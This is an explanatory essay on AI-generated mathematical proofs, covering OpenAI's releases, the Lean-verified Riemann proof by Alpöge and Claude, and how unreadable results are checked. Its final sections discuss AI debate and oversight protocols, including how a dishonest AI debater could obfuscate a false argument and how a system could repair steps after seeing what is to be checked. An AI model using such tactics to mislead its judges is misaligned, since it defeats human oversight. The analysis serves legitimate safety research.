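A month after the Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI published hundreds more results from an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* cites the repository's figures of 722 manuscripts in 372 families of results, from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems. The number of families is not a count of problems solved, because a family can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, and some results are only partial solutions. Some accounts, such as Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, give the figure as 372 problems.

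Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others to correct arguments or clarify their conditions. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. If each family has one main result, that is about 156 results, close to the 162 machine-verified papers that the computer scientists Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton count. By either count, most of the release depended on human readers to find mistakes, and OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof might contain some.

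OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but Engadget notes that OpenAI did not publish the prompts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said people should treat the claim as unverified until they can use the model and reproduce the results. A Lean certificate cannot settle his doubt, which is about how the model produced the proofs.

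### Five physicists and 1,147 pages

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. To solve the prize problem, mathematicians must prove that the theory exists (its equations define a consistent theory without approximations) and that it has a mass gap (it predicts no massless particles). On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that the theory exists. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), a post on the mathematical physicist Peter Woit's blog, quotes the company's timeline, in which its models had a written proof on 9 September and finished the Lean version on 16 October.

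OpenAI gave the 1,147-page manuscript to five physicists led by the Nobel laureate David Gross instead of publishing it. One of them, Arthur Jaffe, had written an essay with Edward Witten on the prize problem. The committee wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it, but a group of mathematicians who advise OpenAI called for the immediate release of the details.

Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the committee declared itself satisfied on 10 November. Its members had checked that the Lean proof, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof. People judged the statement and software checked the steps, much as with Gonthier's four colour proof.

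The committee released the manuscript later that month, after criticism of the secrecy. OpenAI had also announced "a unified completion of the Standard Model", and outsiders could now compare this description with the text, which for a month only OpenAI and the committee had been able to do. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit objects that the theory does not complete the Standard Model because it lacks the Higgs field, which gives particles mass in that model. No kernel can settle this objection, because it concerns what the theorem means for physics.

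### Bad writing or difficult mathematics?

A proof may be unreadable because its author explained it badly or because the argument is too long or intricate for anyone to follow. A better explanation of the same argument can fix only the first problem.

Much of the difficulty in following the Navier–Stokes proof came from the writing. Gómez-Serrano complained that the manuscript doesn't explain which parts are important, which are routine, or how one idea leads to another. A good author would have explained all this without changing the proof. Lei and Ren's version supports this view, although they also had to introduce a new model to make the inner core of the vortex easier to understand.

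Some of the October papers seem to have had the same fault. On the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) relayed the view that most of them were hard to read even for experts, and added that someone asked Claude for a better-written version of one paper and got it. Such a version could help a great deal, but a reader would still have to compare it with the original, since a model may repair or replace an argument while rewriting it, as GPT-6 Astra did with the faulty factorisation.

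The difficulty of the Yang–Mills proof is more likely to come from the mathematics itself. OpenAI's proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Witten told Mint that Balaban's programme was very complicated but that he saw no obvious obstacle in it, and that ten Balabans might have finished it by the 1990s. But nobody has yet tried to write a clear version of the proof's 1,147 pages, so it is too early to tell how much of the difficulty would remain. The million lines of Lean are weak evidence of difficult mathematics, because Lean code spells out steps that a specialist would skip. The same applies to the 17 million lines for the Riemann hypothesis. The four colour theorem is a much clearer case, since capable mathematicians have reworked its proof for fifty years and it still needs a computer.

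### Does a proof count if nobody has absorbed it?

In 1979, DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis argued that mathematicians rely on a theorem because many people have read, doubted, simplified, taught and used it. They were criticizing efforts to prove computer programs correct, which produced proofs so long, mechanical and unreadable that nobody would put them through that process. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) notes that many people think the success of proof assistants has refuted this argument, but holds that part of it survives in a form due to Fetzer (1988). Fetzer pointed out that formal verification establishes relations only among formal objects. It cannot establish how a physical machine will behave, or whether a certified theorem means what mathematicians meant by the conjecture.

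In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply the old argument to the October release. They say that a machine proof nobody can read "fails to function as a proof at all" and conveys only whether it was verified.

The first is that someone has to check the definitions. Euler's formula, which the four colour proof uses for maps, is V − E + F = 2 for a solid with V corners, E edges and F flat faces. But V − E + F is 0 for a picture frame and 4 for a cube with a hollow inside. Mathematicians took about a century to settle which solids the formula applied to, and no proof checker could have done that for them. The Yang–Mills dispute supports this point. But DeMillo and Lipton also predict that formal provers will never confirm that the definitions of truly interesting theorems are sound, and the formal proofs of the four colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture are evidence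 against this.

During the summer of 2026, people and AI agents found bugs in the proof checker Lean. DeMillo and Lipton report that it accepted invalid AI-generated proofs, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. A separate checker called Nanoda missed the errors too, which is serious because running a second checker is a standard defence against faults in the first. DeMillo and Lipton give no evidence that any such bug affected the Navier–Stokes proof, but the episode is a good reason to treat a certificate as very strong evidence rather than certainty.

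DeMillo and Lipton's last reason is that a proof is useful only when people can apply its techniques elsewhere. They write that a manuscript is effectively useless if a graduate student can't extract a new idea from it. The Navier–Stokes proof was already of some use in September, although specialists had to extract its ideas first. DeMillo and Lipton allow for this, since they accept that a machine's insight can become mathematics once people have criticised and absorbed it. They challenge AI companies to choose one result, present it at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and send someone who can answer questions from the floor.

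Others are more willing to rely on the certificate while people work to understand the proof. Before these events, Terence Tao said in Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* that making AI systems write in a formally verified language would, in principle, solve most of the problem of convincing but false proofs. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London pointed out that some papers have twenty authors who each understand one part, while nobody understands the whole. His comparison is only partly reassuring, because each part of such a paper has at least one author who can explain it, while there may be nobody who can explain a new machine proof. According to the predictions that theHigherGeometer passed on, people would in time read the proofs, fix them where necessary and write enlightening versions.

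Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, says in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes results Lean has verified but doesn't know they are true until he has studied them himself. He calls believing them on Lean's word an appeal to authority. In *After Math* (2026), the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede distinguish a logical notion of proof from one that requires the proof to be intelligible. In their view, OpenAI answered the Navier–Stokes question but has not yet solved the problem, because a solution needs a proof that mathematicians can understand and use.

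Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, among the highest honours in mathematics, published a statement on 11 September that criticised "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. Maynard, who signed it, told NPR that the purpose had always been to gain the understanding behind the answer, not only the answer itself. OpenAI then set up its advisory group to help review and publish results, but gave it no say in how fast the company pursues new ones.

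The pace of publication may matter more than the dispute over what counts as a proof. Lei and Ren's two papers on a single result appeared about two months apart. If two specialists spent two months on each of the 372 families in the October release, the work would take about 124 person-years. Many of the results are surely easier than Navier–Stokes, and AI systems can help with the rewriting. But OpenAI released them all on one day, and DeMillo and Lipton's warning that human attention is limited applies even if a certificate is enough to establish a theorem.

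## Can an unreadable machine result be made readable afterwards?

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no paper. Others checked the proof within a day and began to shorten and explain it within a week, so the case is a good test of whether people can understand a machine result after the fact.

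Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps. According to Hindustan Times, Alpöge admitted that he was not yet an expert in those parts and that his own summary of them "might make zero sense".

He also wrote in his note that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, and many reports repeated the figure. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), he said on X on 23 November that the number was a joke. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes the post, in which he explained that he had not wanted "any slop writeup attached to this problem" and could not produce anything readable himself. He also admitted that the Lean code was full of garbage, although it compiled.

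### What the Lean community certified

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … wherever that sum is finite. Mathematicians extend the function to every complex number s except 1. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part ½. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reproduces the formal statement of the hypothesis, which takes only a couple of lines and was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.

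Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement of 21 November, answers all four:

1. The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed.
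3. The code proves that statement and not an altered one. Two independent programs compared the theorem in Alpöge's files with a separate copy that relied only on Mathlib.
4. The steps are valid. Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted them.

Two of those checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem, as long as set theory is consistent. Such a proof is a better safeguard than running more checkers, since Lean and Nanoda missed the same errors that summer.

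The joint statement doesn't mention the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge also claimed. His code proves it only for Dirichlet L-functions, which mathematicians use to study primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. Sutherland checked those theorems too. The Lean and Mathlib communities also left it to other mathematicians to explain the new ideas in the proof. Torres (2026) points out in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the communities had no written argument to compare with the code, so a mismatch like the one Bastounis and colleagues found in the Navier–Stokes proof could not arise.

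### The argument in outline

Within days, the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki published an illustrated guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). It divides the argument into one hard estimate and two steps that mathematicians understand well.

According to the estimate, a total calculated from the primes up to x, minus its expected value, stays below about √x throughout certain stretches of the number line, and such stretches occur however far out one goes.

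A zero of the zeta function with a real part above ½ would break this limit. If the real part were 0.6, for example, the difference would swing by roughly x to the power of 0.6. When x is a trillion, that is about 16 million, while √x is only one million, and the gap widens as x grows. So if the limit holds, no zero can have a real part above ½. The zeros that matter come in mirror-image pairs on either side of ½, so a zero below ½ would have a partner above it. They must therefore all lie on the line.

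The hard estimate adapts a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 for a similar problem about curves. To show that a curve had few points of a certain kind, Stepanov built a polynomial with a repeated zero at each of them. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each point is a five-fold zero, there can be at most 200 points.

Stepanov's method uses calculus to produce the repeated zeros, but Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that this technique does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge instead uses a long chain of transformations called theta lifts, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Root.cz, a Czech technology site, describes a central idea of the proof as a conflict between how divisible certain objects are and how large they can be. In the simplest case, a whole number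 divisible by 2¹⁰⁰ that lies strictly between −2¹⁰⁰ and 2¹⁰⁰ must be zero.

Someone who follows this outline can see why the estimate would prove the hypothesis, which is roughly what Bassler meant by global surveyability. But they can't see why the estimate is true, which is nearly all of the difficulty.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Volunteers first tried to shorten the proof automatically with a project called rh-trim, which deleted code that the final theorems never used. According to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, a Chinese report on the shortened proof, this shortened the proof by at most about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled.

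Nearly all the code was therefore in use, but that didn't make it necessary. Suppose a proof requires only that some number be below 100, and the code takes ten thousand lines to show that it is below 3. A program that looks for unused code will keep all ten thousand lines, even if a ten-line argument would have been enough.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two much shorter versions, produced with Claude. Sernau said he replaced definitions with what they stood for until he had one long, flat proof, then looked for simplifications and organized the result into definitions again. This let him remove repetition across separate files. Some parts needed new arguments, one of which eliminated all the material related to Vandiver's conjecture, an old problem in number theory.

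The compact edition has about 76,000 lines of code, roughly 1/200 as many as the original. It proves the same five theorems, so anyone can check it the same way. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all six kernels he ran accepted it on 26 November, after five hours. If a mistake in shortening a formal proof makes the proof invalid, checking will catch it, so it is safe to let an AI system try drastic changes.

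Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* argued shortly after the announcement that shortening a proof requires understanding it. Sernau's result suggests that people, at least, don't need to understand the whole proof to shorten it. Claude wrote all the code and documentation, while the researchers gave it direction and advice. According to the project's notes, no mathematician has read the shorter proof all the way through.

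Much of the original length came from background material. ITHome reports that the final argument made up 6.6% of the proof, or a little over a million lines. The rest built the tools for it, including many established theories that Mathlib lacked. Letovsky proposes measuring a proof relative to a shared library. By that measure, those theories would add almost nothing once Mathlib included them.

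Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Claude produced a Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines. People already understood the theorem through Andrew Wiles's proof, which takes about 130 pages including a companion paper with Richard Taylor, although it relies on a great deal of earlier work. So millions of lines of Lean don't show that an argument is beyond human understanding.

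Even 76,000 lines may be far more than the proof needs. A developer commented that when Sernau's version appeared, he had completed about 70% of his own in 35,000 lines, using GPT-6.2 Sol. At that rate the whole proof would take about 50,000 lines, but he had not finished it, and the remaining part might have been the hardest.

### Why the edition for readers is longer

Sernau and colleagues wrote the compact edition to use as little code as possible. They wrote the readable edition for people, with a clearer structure, extensive documentation and navigation guides. The last column below is again based on five seconds per line, eight hours a day.

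| Edition | Lines of code | Comments and blank lines | Time to read every line once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | about 17 million | hardly any comments | 8 years |
| Compact | 76,000 | 37,000 | 20 days |
| Readable | 300,000 | 177,000 | 83 days |

Comments account for only part of the difference, since the readable edition also has nearly four times as much code. A reader may learn little from very short Lean code. For example, the earlier proof that no square number ends in 2 can be done in Lean with a single command, "decide", which makes the computer try all ten last digits. A person would learn more from a list of the ten squares, even though the list is longer and makes the result no more certain.

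The two editions fit the earlier argument that removing repetition helps readers but cutting a proof to its shortest form removes steps they need. Nobody has tested whether mathematicians learn more from the longer edition.

Neither edition is a substitute for a paper, which can leave out most of the routine steps and spend its pages on the ideas.

### Thirteen missing pieces and 1,687 pages

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, posted a 164-page exposition the day after the announcement and a 265-page version the next day. He wrote them with Claude, Codex and Gemini, in the style of ordinary number theory. According to Root.cz, his analysis explains the basic argument in 15 steps.

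Rubinstein shows how the Riemann hypothesis follows from one main inequality and two further estimates. He proves the two estimates from published theorems and reduces the main inequality to thirteen statements in classical language. The exposition doesn't prove any of the thirteen outright, but he does work out the simplest case in full. A reader can follow how the hypothesis depends on the thirteen statements, but has to rely on Lean for their proofs.

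The exposition is still progress. Before it, a mathematician who wanted to understand the main inequality had to search 175,187 files with hardly any comments. Now thirteen people could each take one of the missing statements and try to find a readable proof.

Two longer versions try to cover the entire argument in ordinary mathematical language. The rh-lean-roadmap project's version has 1,687 pages, and Naskręcki's has 1,155. At an hour a page, which would not be slow for unfamiliar mathematics, a full-time reader would need about seven months to read the shorter one, though a seminar could divide the work.

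By 30 November, nobody had reported reading the whole proof in any form. Root.cz notes that AI did much of the work on both long versions and that neither had yet had a complete independent human review. As with the Navier–Stokes manuscript, the Lean certificate doesn't cover the prose, so someone has to compare the prose with the code or check it like any other proof.

Meanwhile, on 29 November, Axiom Math announced that it had used the method to extend the proof to a wider family of zeta functions. An independent check the next day confirmed that its code compiled and assumed exactly three outside results, but people still had to verify that the code's versions of those results matched the literature. DeMillo and Lipton argue that a proof becomes useful when others can apply its techniques elsewhere. If the extension holds, the proof will have met that standard in nine days, although that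 wouldn't show how much of it anyone understands.

### Digesting a proof

On the day of the announcement, Terence Tao compared three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were. Digesting a proof means finding out which steps are essential, simplifying the rest, and connecting the ideas to mathematics people already know. According to Torres's summary of the comparison, a claimed proof about fluids without viscosity was readable, a claimed proof by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster about the Navier–Stokes equations with no outside force was readable but incomplete, and the Riemann proof existed only in Lean.

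A mathematician who finds a proof has usually started to digest it before publishing it. She has tried approaches that failed and learned why, so she knows which steps matter and which are technical details. Superinteressante reports that Tao calls this surrounding knowledge the "penumbra" of a proof. Alpöge's Lean files contain only the steps that worked, and he admits he does not yet understand many of them. Others have to reconstruct much of the penumbra, for instance by removing an assumption and seeing where the argument fails.

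Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, wrote on 23 November that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things". Mathematicians knew that Alpöge's proof was right but could not follow it. They had the opposite problem with a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, which they could read without knowing whether it was right. Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted the draft, which claimed to prove the generalised hypothesis, on the same day that Alpöge's proof was published. Vakil's colleague Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems, which they had found with the help of AI models.

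Conrad told the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. The release supports his objection because Alpöge left others to work out what 17 million lines of badly organised code did. He also initially provided no licence, so it was unclear whether they could legally adapt the code. If such releases became common, mathematicians could spend much of their time explaining results chosen by whoever had the most computing power.

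Calegari also tells his students that the aim is to understand, not to be the first to press a button, but he defended Alpöge. Using an image from the mathematician Daniel Litt, he compared Alpöge to someone who finds the right book in a library of every possible book and takes it off the shelf. Alpöge never claimed to have written the book in the traditional way. Calegari wrote, "Now the work on RH can begin."

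His defence is persuasive for this proof. Alpöge was open about what he did not understand, and publishing the code let outsiders check and explain it immediately. But this approach depends on people being willing to explain the result. Dozens volunteered within a day for the most famous problem in mathematics, and there might be no volunteers for a less famous one.

### Chess concepts and detector designs

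Researchers have also extracted ideas from machine results outside mathematics. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and it plays better than any person, but its moves come without explanations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) looked for patterns in the network's internal activity that corresponded to ideas about how to play. They kept the ideas that seemed new compared with human games and that another network could learn from examples.

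Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these ideas, studied AlphaZero's choices in similar positions, and tried a fresh set. All four did better the second time. The sample was small, and practice may explain part of the gain. A full version of Michie's test would also need grandmasters who had studied the positions without seeing AlphaZero's moves. The study suggests that experts can learn some ideas from an opaque system, but each idea is only a small part of the network's skill.

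In *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2025), Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari used a program to design detectors for gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space from colliding black holes. The program searched through arrangements of lasers, mirrors and other parts, and found 50 designs that outperformed the best human designs in simulations. Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that the early designs looked like a mess, with no sense of symmetry. After months of work, the researchers understood why one of them performed so well. It sent light round an extra ring, about three kilometres long, which reduced quantum noise. Russian physicists had worked out the principle decades earlier, but nobody had tried it in an experiment of this kind.

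The messy design thus had a short explanation using known physics. Chess players had no existing words for AlphaZero's ideas, so the grandmasters had to learn them from examples.

### First length and lasting complexity

The length of a machine's first version is only an upper limit on how long a result has to be, and someone may soon find a much shorter version. For example, the results OpenAI released in October included a 49-page proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Superinteressante reports that a few weeks later, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he had summarised the argument in half a page. A specialist can fill in far more from half a page than most people could, but the summary shows that the main idea was much shorter than the proof.

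A proof that is long at first can also stay long. The proof of the four colour theorem still needs a computer after fifty years of work. When Appel and Haken published it, nobody could have predicted from its length alone that it would go unsimplified for so much longer than a proof of 17 million lines.

A result's initial length is weak evidence of lasting complexity, especially when the system had no reason to write briefly. Its length after people and AI systems have seriously tried to shorten it is better evidence. For the Riemann hypothesis, five days of rewriting reduced the code about 200-fold, so most of the original length was avoidable. It is still unclear how much of the remaining length is avoidable. Alpöge expects most of his argument to prove unnecessary once someone finds a simpler route, but the main inequality draws on several large areas of number theory, and a reader may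 need to learn a good deal of each. Readable proofs of Rubinstein's thirteen statements, or repeated failures to find them, would be more informative than another reduction in the number of lines.

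## What can spot-checks establish about a theory nobody has read in full?

Checking a few hundred random lines of the Riemann proof adds little, because Lean's kernel has already checked every line. No kernel can do the same for a theory about nature or an argument that depends on human judgement. If the theory or argument is too long to read, people have to judge the whole from the parts they have time to check.

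### One bad step in a million

Suppose a fraction f of a theory's steps are bad. A randomly chosen step is good with probability 1 − f, so the probability that m random checks all miss the bad steps is

(1 − f)ᵐ

If 1% of a theory's steps are bad, 300 random checks will miss them all about 5% of the time, whether the theory has a million steps or ten billion. But if only one step in a million-step theory is bad, 300 checks will find it about 3 times in 10,000. A reader would have to check 950,000 steps to have a 95% chance of finding it.

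Spot-checks can miss rare errors, and how much that matters depends on the damage one error can do. In a table of planetary positions, a wrong entry misplaces one planet on one night, and astronomers could still use a table with errors in 1% of its entries. Plain sampling suits theories like this, where an error in one part doesn't affect the others. In a proof, however, a single invalid step can leave the theorem unproved. If 300 random steps of a million-step proof are all valid, a reader can be fairly confident that fewer than about 10,000 steps are invalid, but that gives them no reason to believe the theorem.

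The system that writes the theory must also finish the text before anyone chooses which steps to check. Otherwise, it could repair the steps a reader asks about and leave the others as they were.

### Spreading a flaw through the whole proof

In the early 1990s, computer scientists found a way round this limit for formal proofs. They showed how to rewrite a proof so that a flaw anywhere in it shows up in a large share of places, which means that a few random looks are enough. The rewritten version is a probabilistically checkable proof, or PCP. According to the PCP theorem, there is a number K, the same for every proof, such that:

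- A machine can rewrite any formal proof of length n as a new text whose length is at most a fixed power of n.
- A checker needs to read only K letters of the new text, at places it chooses at random.
- If the original proof is valid, the checker always accepts the new text.
- If the statement has no proof of length n or less, the checker rejects any text at least 99% of the time.

Three independent runs reduce the risk of accepting such a statement to one in a million.

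A question about odd and even numbers shows how a single flaw can become easy to find. In a proof with a million steps, we can toss a coin for each step to decide whether to include it in a group, then ask whether the group contains an odd or even number of flawed steps. A valid proof always gives zero, which is even, while a proof with any flaws gives an odd number exactly half the time. This is because all possible groups can be sorted into pairs that differ only in whether they include one particular flawed step, and exactly one group in each pair has an odd number of flaws. If we ask the question twenty times, with new coin tosses each time, the chance that a flawed proof gives only even answers is less than one in a million.

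Counting the flaws in half a million steps would take too long, so the rewritten proof has to provide the answers in advance. In the simplest version, it is a vast table, and the checker can work out any of these answers from a few entries. A dishonest author could invent the entries, but the entries for two groups determine the entry for their combination, and the checker also tests at random places whether the entries are consistent.

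A table with an entry for every group would have at least 2 to the power of a million entries, so the proof of the PCP theorem uses polynomials to keep the text short. Two different polynomials of degree 1,000 agree in at most 1,000 places. If there are a million places, they differ in at least 99.9% of them, so checking one place at random will almost certainly reveal the difference.

This requires a formal statement, a complete formal proof and a machine that goes through every step to rewrite it. A kernel can already check most formal proofs in a few hours, so rewriting them would save little time. The idea is more useful when one computer has done a long calculation and another has to check the result with much less computation. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) note in *How to Avoid Debate* that short certificates for this purpose are already widely used.

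Spot-checking a probabilistically checkable proof, like checking a proof with a kernel, doesn't show why a theorem is true, whether the formal statement is the intended one, or whether a law of nature holds. Rewriting a proof in this form also makes it even harder to read.

### When the steps are human judgements

Many arguments contain steps that only a person can assess, such as whether a study was well designed or a clause in a contract is fair. Chen and colleagues explain that the classical methods don't work for such arguments, because those methods need a mathematical definition of every step. A checker can ask a person for a judgement but has no formula for how the person reaches it. According to Chen and colleagues, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no method with a single untrusted system works for every calculation of this kind. If a conclusion depends on a thousand unrelated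 judgements all being right, somebody has to check all thousand.

Chen and colleagues avoid this problem when the conclusion is robust, meaning that it would stay the same even if a small fraction of the judgements were wrong. Suppose a conclusion would hold even if up to 1% of the judgements behind it were wrong. If the conclusion is false and the reasoning between the judgements is sound, more than 1% of them must be wrong, so 300 random checks will find an error about 95% of the time. This is true whether there are a hundred thousand judgements or ten million.

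Checking the reasoning is harder because each question may depend on earlier answers, so a dishonest system could steer the argument towards questions that suit it. In one of Chen and colleagues' protocols, the system must first send checksums, short numbers calculated from long lists of questions and answers. It must then prove that the questions follow from the earlier answers and that the questions and answers match the checksums, so it cannot adjust its answers to suit the checks.

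Redundancy can sometimes make a fragile conclusion robust. Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing a question, or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps with careless mistakes, but not with a misconception that everyone shares.

### Using a second system to find the step worth checking

A reader who knew where the flaw was would need only one check. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed using a second AI system to find it. In their method, called debate, one system defends an answer, another attacks it, and a human judge decides which wins. The second system wins by finding a mistake, which rewards it for searching the whole argument and showing the judge the weakest point.

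*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large change to a computer program. The critic claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The defender traces the calculation step by step, and the critic disputes a single step, which calls a library of existing code. The defender cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the program uses a different version of the library. The judge now only has to look up a version number, without understanding the rest of the code.

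The judge's share of the work can be tiny. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a calculation of s simple steps, each combining two earlier values. The defender writes down the result of every step, and the critic names one that is wrong. The judge reads only that step's number, result and two inputs, which takes log₂ s + 3 bits, or 33 bits for a billion steps.

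So a judge who looks at only one step in a billion can still catch a single flaw, provided the critic finds it first. If the defender has written out the whole calculation, the critic can find the flaw by repeating the calculation. But debate was also meant for arguments far too long to write out. In these, the debaters expand only the disputed part, and the critic must somehow know which part to dispute. The mathematical guarantees for such arguments originally assumed debaters with unlimited computing power.

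Chen and colleagues also object that debate depends on two equally able systems, at least one of them truthful, and that developers may not be able to count on either.

### A flaw that neither debater can locate

In 2020, the AI safety researchers Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported tests of debate on physics problems, with people as debaters and judges. They fixed several flaws in the method, including ones that let debaters give evasive answers or change the meaning of a word halfway through. But they found no remedy for obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither can find the faulty step.

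There is a general recipe for such arguments. Suppose a debater wants to defend the false claim that a drug is safe. She picks a statement that experts consider about 50% likely, such as "the drug binds only to protein X", and makes two claims:

1. The drug binds only to protein X.
2. If the drug binds only to protein X, it is safe.

Suppose someone argues that an unsafe drug is safe by making two claims that together imply it. At least one claim must be false, but nobody knows which. She can then defend each claim by splitting it into two more in the same way, using another uncertain statement. In formal logic, exactly one claim is false at every stage. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 claims, and each is about equally likely to be the false one.

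Factoring is a harder case because a debater can know that a claim is false without being able to find the false part. A quick test can show that a number with hundreds of digits is not prime without revealing its factors. If a debater insists that such a number is prime, she can divide the range of possible factors into ten intervals and claim that none of them contains a factor. Her opponent knows that she is wrong, but to say which interval contains a factor, he would have to make progress on factoring the number, and nobody knows a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer.

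The judge cannot reject every argument of this kind, because a correct argument may also be long and face a critic who insists that it contains a mistake somewhere. Any step the judge checks will be right in the honest argument and almost certainly right in the obfuscated one, which leaves the judge relying on plain sampling. If each claim splits into ten and the debate lasts six rounds, a critic who chooses at random has a one-in-a-million chance of finding the one false claim.

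In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2025 paper, the critic only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true, rather than point to the flaw. The defender then challenges one of these estimates as too high or too low, and the two continue with that claim. The defender scores points if the estimate is wrong, and the score depends on the size of the error.

Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither system knows which. The critic can say that exactly one is false and that each is 90% likely to be true. The defender will probably pick a true claim, and the critic's estimate for that claim will be off by ten percentage points. If the same thing happens in the next round, the error is about one point. So the defender gains little from hiding the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a critic can always produce estimates that the defender cannot, on average, tell from the truth. The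 critic needs only moderately more computing power than the defender if each claim splits into only a few others.

This protection against false arguments also makes some correct ones lose. If a conclusion depends on many claims all being true, slight doubts about each can add up to serious doubt about the conclusion. The guarantee for honest defenders therefore covers only stable arguments, in which small changes to the probabilities of the individual claims have little effect on the conclusion.

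Barnes praised the technical work in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen and Irving's post about the protocol, but she did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Her caution seems justified, because the original difficulty was to tell long correct arguments from obfuscated ones, and the protocol does not do this when both are unstable.

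Methods for checking AI systems also need checking. The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by a faulty definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed it, and are co-authors on the corrected version of July 2026.

### How many mistakes can the conclusion survive?

In October, the same three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). The critic can either show that the conclusion depends too much on individual claims, which wins the debate at once, or pick a claim at random to examine further.

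Suppose both sides agree that the answer to a question depends on what most of 99 published papers show, and the defender says that 66 of them support its answer. If a majority does not support it, the defender must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, because at most 49 can support it. Checking one of the 66 at random therefore has at least a 26% chance of exposing a false claim, and checking ten at random would miss all the false claims only about 5% of the time. If the defender had claimed 50 supporting papers, a single error would change the result and the critic might have to check all 50, so the protocol would reject an argument that fragile.

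Li and colleagues measure fragility by fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. Each claim gets a weight of zero or more, chosen so that any set of claims whose reversal would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. ρ is the smallest possible total weight of all the claims. With 66 supporting papers, a weight of 1/17 each is enough, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. The critic picks a claim at random, with probability proportional to its weight. If the conclusion is false, the false claims have a total weight of at least 1, so the critic picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

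Each paper's correctness may rest on further claims, so a debate can go several levels deep. With d levels, a debate exposes a false answer with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ. If each claim rests on 99 others, there are about 9.5 billion claims at the fifth level. If ρ is 4, a five-level debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of exposing a false answer, so about 3,000 debates, each ending in a single human judgement, are enough to expose it with 95% confidence.

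This guarantee holds for every question, whereas the 2025 guarantee held only on average over many questions. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does. But the guarantee depends on the judge being right about each claim at the bottom, so a consistent error by judges could still lead them to accept a false answer.

For an argument in which every claim must hold, ρ is the number of claims at each level, and the advantage disappears. Li and colleagues prove that other protocols face the same limit. Suppose such an argument ends in a million unrelated human judgements, each of which can be learned only by asking for it. To be right at least 95% of the time, the critic and the judge would together have to ask for at least 900,000 of them.

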